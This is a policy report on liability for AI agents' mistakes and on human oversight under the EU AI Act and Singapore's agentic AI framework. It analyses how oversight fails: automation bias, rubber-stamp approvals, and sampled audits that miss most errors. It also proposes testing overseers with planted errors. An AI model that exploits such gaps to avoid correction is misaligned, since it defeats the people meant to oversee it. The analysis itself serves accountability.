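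Developers have less reason to prevent their agents' mistakes when users bear the losses. Suppose one order in 1,000 is an unwanted purchase that costs $500, for an average loss of 50 cents per order. A better checkout step would halve the mistakes, saving 25 cents per order, and would cost the developer ten cents per order. If users bear the losses, the developer may gain nothing from adding the step, because customers cannot see the difference. If the developer bears them, it will add the step and can charge 35 cents more per order to cover the step and the remaining losses. Users then pay a higher price but are 15 cents per order better off overall.

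Full compensation could make users careless, though. If they stopped reading prompts and mistakes rose to one in 800 orders, the average loss would be 62.5 cents. Adding the new step would bring the total cost to 72.5 cents, more than the original 50. A developer facing such losses might also ask for confirmation before every click, which would bring back approval fatigue, or stop offering purchases.

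The case for holding deployers liable is strongest when a business uses an agent to deal with other people. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because a company that could blame its software would have a reason to replace accountable employees with it. The business, unlike the client, chooses the agent's task and access, and can insure itself and spread the cost across its customers. Schneier accepts that liability could make many current uses of agents commercially unviable. That would be good where the harm exceeds the benefit, but a small company may also give up a useful agent because it cannot estimate the risk.

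A right to compensation also has to be practical to use. People at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue developers over small losses, because legal costs are high and most online services use arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group. A developer that is legally liable for a million $20 mistakes may therefore pay for very few of them.

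The 1978 rules on electronic payments offer a possible compromise, in which the customer bears a small share of the loss and has a deadline for reporting it, while the bank bears most of the rest. The Consumer Bankers Association credits these rules with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. Card networks promise customers further protection and recover its cost through fees on merchants.

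A similar rule for consumers' agents might make the user pay the first $50 of an unwanted purchase, and the developer pay the rest if the agent exceeded a limit the user had clearly set. A user who had set no limit would bear more of the loss. A business such as the manager's could negotiate its own terms, but should remain liable to a client who had no say in how it used the agent.

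## What regulators require of organisations that use agents

Regulators can require a company to train the people who supervise its agent, or to keep the agent's logs, even if the agent has harmed nobody, whereas a client can claim compensation only after losing something. The EU's AI Act imposes duties like these for some agents, but probably not for the one that cut the software bill. Singapore has published voluntary advice that covers both kinds of agent.

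### Which agents count as high-risk in the EU

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law requires an outside body to assess, such as many medical devices. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in the list in Annex III of the Act. National Law Review mentions employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and the list also covers biometrics, migration and the courts.

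Suppose the company also wants an agent to rank 200 applicants for a job and email the ones it rejects. Sorting job applications is on the list, unlike reducing a software bill.

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification starts from the purpose the developer specifies. A general office agent will therefore often fall outside the high-risk rules, even if a hiring agent built on the same model falls inside them. But under Article 25, a company that changes a general system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk also takes on the developer's duties. The manager might conceivably make such a change by typing "rank these applicants" into the office agent.

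It is unclear whether one such request would be enough. The Act gave the Commission until February 2, 2026 to publish guidelines on classification. The Commission issued *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) in May and still described them as a draft on its website in September.

Some systems with a listed purpose are exempt from the duties because they pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. An agent that only renames the applicants' files might be exempt, but one that scores the applicants would not be, because the exemption never covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate people.

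According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), people who use an agent for purely personal purposes have no deployer's duties, so someone whose agent books a family holiday does not have to keep its logs.

### What Article 14 lets the overseer do

Article 14 mainly concerns the developer, which the Act calls the "provider". According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The developer can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The measures must give overseers five abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

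Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems. The recruiter might need to know that the agent reads scanned documents badly, and to notice if it has rejected everyone who sent one.

They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. This is a rather weak requirement, because people can know about the tendency and still give in to it. In their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues warned programmers in the instructions that the supplied checks were limited, but the programmers still fixed only 39% of the silent defects.

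Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 82 might mean that an applicant's CV contained 82% of the keywords in the advertisement, not that the applicant has an 82% chance of doing the job well.

The people overseeing an AI system must be able to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter can easily ignore a ranking of candidates, but overriding an agent is much harder once it has emailed 150 rejections, so the recruiter needs a chance to step in before it sends them.

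Finally, overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that halts it "in a safe state". If the recruiter stops the agent after 70 emails, a safe state would mean that the other 80 stay unsent and the recruiter can see who has already received one.

Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch. Its most specific requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities.

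### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

An overseer with all five abilities may still be untrained, overworked or afraid to contradict the agent. Article 26 therefore places duties on the organisation that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists them, and these matter most for the hiring agent:

| Deployer's duty | For the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Follow the developer's instructions for use | Do not use it for senior jobs if the instructions exclude them |
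| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Choose a recruiter who can reject the agent's ranking and has time to read the applications |
| Use relevant and representative input data, where the deployer controls it | Do not base the ranking on the CVs of past employees from one university |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the developer and authorities if it may present a risk | Stop using it if it seems to disadvantage older applicants |
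| Keep its automatic logs for at least six months, where the deployer controls them | Save the scores, the emails and the recruiter's changes |
| Inform the people about whom it makes or helps make decisions | Tell applicants that the company uses the agent |

An employer that uses a high-risk system on its own staff must inform them and their representatives beforehand.

*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised an early draft of the Act for saying little about overseers' own responsibilities. Article 26 still places the duties on the organisation, not on the recruiter. That seems fair, since the organisation decides how much time and authority the recruiter has.

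The incidents that Vogel cites took a median of 70 days to discover, so six months of logs should cover many failures. But if the developer holds the logs, the deployer may have none to keep. The deployer should therefore secure a right to export them before it buys the agent.

Breaking these rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for smaller companies.

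### When the EU duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. It cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI, for any AI system used at work | Already applies |
| Articles 14 and 26, for Annex III purposes such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
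| Articles 14 and 26, for regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

Outside the public sector, the high-risk rules will apply to older systems only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A company could therefore start using a hiring agent in November 2027 and have no duties under Article 26 for years. It is less clear whether the rules would apply if the developer replaced the agent's model, which developers do often.

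If the company is in the EU, the main duty here that already applies to the subscription job is to support staff's knowledge of AI. The 2026 regulation softened this duty, so the company does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of knowledge. It could sensibly comply by spending an hour teaching the manager how the agent handles deletion warnings.

The regulation also mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The entry adds no duty for companies that use agents.

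### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework specifically for agents on January 22, 2026. Chan explains in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the current version, is dated May 20, was updated on June 5, and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies.

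IMDA asks organisations to limit what an agent can do before they start using it. The agent should have only the tools and data its task requires, and no more power than the person who authorised it. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt.

The framework divides responsibility among an organisation's leaders, product teams, security staff and users. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity and tying that identity to whoever is accountable for the agent. The accountable party can be a department, or even another agent that supervises the first, so a company that wants to avoid diffused responsibility should name a person. PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, has a "use case owner" who remains accountable for responsible use of its report-writing agents.

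People should approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for that agent, and users may add their own checkpoints. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring the approver to write down a reason. This might make approvers think about the decision, or they might paste in the same reason each time.

Organisations should also tell users that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, how it uses their data, and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents should learn how the agents commonly fail and keep enough skill to do the job when the agent is unavailable.

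The software company Dayos shows how a business might apply this. It sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its AI agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. The agent may not work on the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

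Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, which is questionable. If a reset lets an impostor into an account, the company can reset the password again, but the impostor will still know whatever they read in the meantime.

### Reducing oversight in stages

Audits like the one at Dayos raise the problem of how much work a person must check once an agent seems reliable. One answer is to reduce the checking in stages. Suppose a regulator lets an AI system issue acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of creams, and a physician checks less of its work as the number of patients grows:

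| Patients | What a physician does | If the prescription is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription | The physician can stop it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | The patient may already be using the treatment |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | The physician will miss it unless it is in the sample |

This order makes sense because the physician checks most closely when there is least evidence about the system. But even if the physician finds no errors among the first 100 patients and misses none, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it could be as high as about 0.6%.

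In the last stage, the physician's chance of finding a problem depends on how many prescriptions they check. If a share *p* of prescriptions are wrong and the physician checks *n* at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The sample sizes below are illustrative.

| Prescriptions checked | If 0.1% are wrong | If 1% are wrong | If 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
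| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |

If 5% of prescriptions were wrong, a physician who checked a sample of 20 each week would probably find an error within a week or two. If 1% were wrong, the physician would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding an error, which would take 15 weeks. These figures assume that the physician recognises every error. If they recognised only half, the chance of finding an error in a sample of 20 at the 1% rate would fall from 18% to about 10%.

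Checking a sample of a system's decisions can show that the system is getting worse, but it does little for patients whose cases aren't checked. That may be acceptable for prescribing acne creams from a short list, but not for irreversible actions such as closing accounts.

The number of past cases is also a weak reason to reduce oversight if the system has changed since then. IMDA suggests that replacing a model may call for a full review. After such a change, a cautious regulator could require the physician to go back to approving each prescription. At 12 downgrades a month, the office manager's first 100 would take more than eight months, and the developer might well replace the model before then.

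### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that people often cannot provide the oversight expected of them, and that the policies therefore create a false sense of security. This helps to legitimise flawed systems and lets vendors and government agencies avoid responsibility for harm.

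The same could happen with the hiring agent. It might mark down applicants who have taken career breaks, and the recruiter might approve its list without noticing. The company could then defend itself by claiming that a human made every decision, even though the recruiter's review did nothing to protect the applicants.

The evidence on agents gives Green's first point considerable support. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, overstates the case when it says there is "no evidence that it actually works", because people in Yan's experiment who approved every action individually blocked roughly 60% of the unrequested ones. How well oversight works evidently depends on the people, the task and the design of the check, so a regulator could require each organisation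 to test its own arrangement.

Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case before it could use the algorithm.

EU law leaves room to require test results. Article 14 of the AI Act says people must be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively", and the Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, in which it could ask for such results. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns deployers that they will need to show how they use, monitor and log each system, and how they escalate problems. But a company could produce all those records even if the recruiter overseeing its system had never caught a mistake.

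Better proof for the hiring agent might contain the following:

| Evidence | What the company would show |
|---|---|
| The errors that matter | A list with the harm each could do, such as rejecting a strong applicant whose CV the agent could not read |
| A test with planted errors | How many the recruiters caught, and how many good decisions they wrongly changed, on an ordinary working day |
| A comparison | Results from the agent alone, the recruiter alone and the two together |
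| A stopping drill | How long the recruiter took to halt the agent, and how many emails had already gone out |
| Use of authority | Cases in which a recruiter overruled the agent, and whether the decision stood |
| Limits and repeat tests | The catch rate below which the company suspends the agent, and a new test after each major change |

The comparison is necessary because an overseer can make decisions worse. Suppose the agent alone would wrongly reject five strong applicants. If the recruiter accepts two of them but rejects three other strong applicants, six are rejected instead of five.

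Measuring the catch rate reliably also requires many planted errors, perhaps 100 or more. A small company may not be able to afford such a test for every agent, but several companies using the same product could share the cost. Each would still need to check that its own recruiters had as much time and training as those in the test.

IMDA recommends tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. These figures are easy to collect and could reveal a reviewer who approves 60 actions in a minute, but like approval rates, they are not a substitute for testing reviewers with planted errors.

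A company that tests itself by planting errors has a reason to choose easy ones, so an independent tester should choose at least some of them. The regulator must also be able to act on a bad result by requiring a different safeguard or forbidding the use. Otherwise the test would just add to the paperwork that makes a flawed system look respectable.

Proof of good oversight would still not fully answer Green's objection. If the company tells the agent to prefer applicants without career breaks, a careful recruiter could confirm that the agent followed this rule perfectly. Somebody must also decide whether the company should use the rule at all, and testing the recruiter's vigilance cannot settle that.
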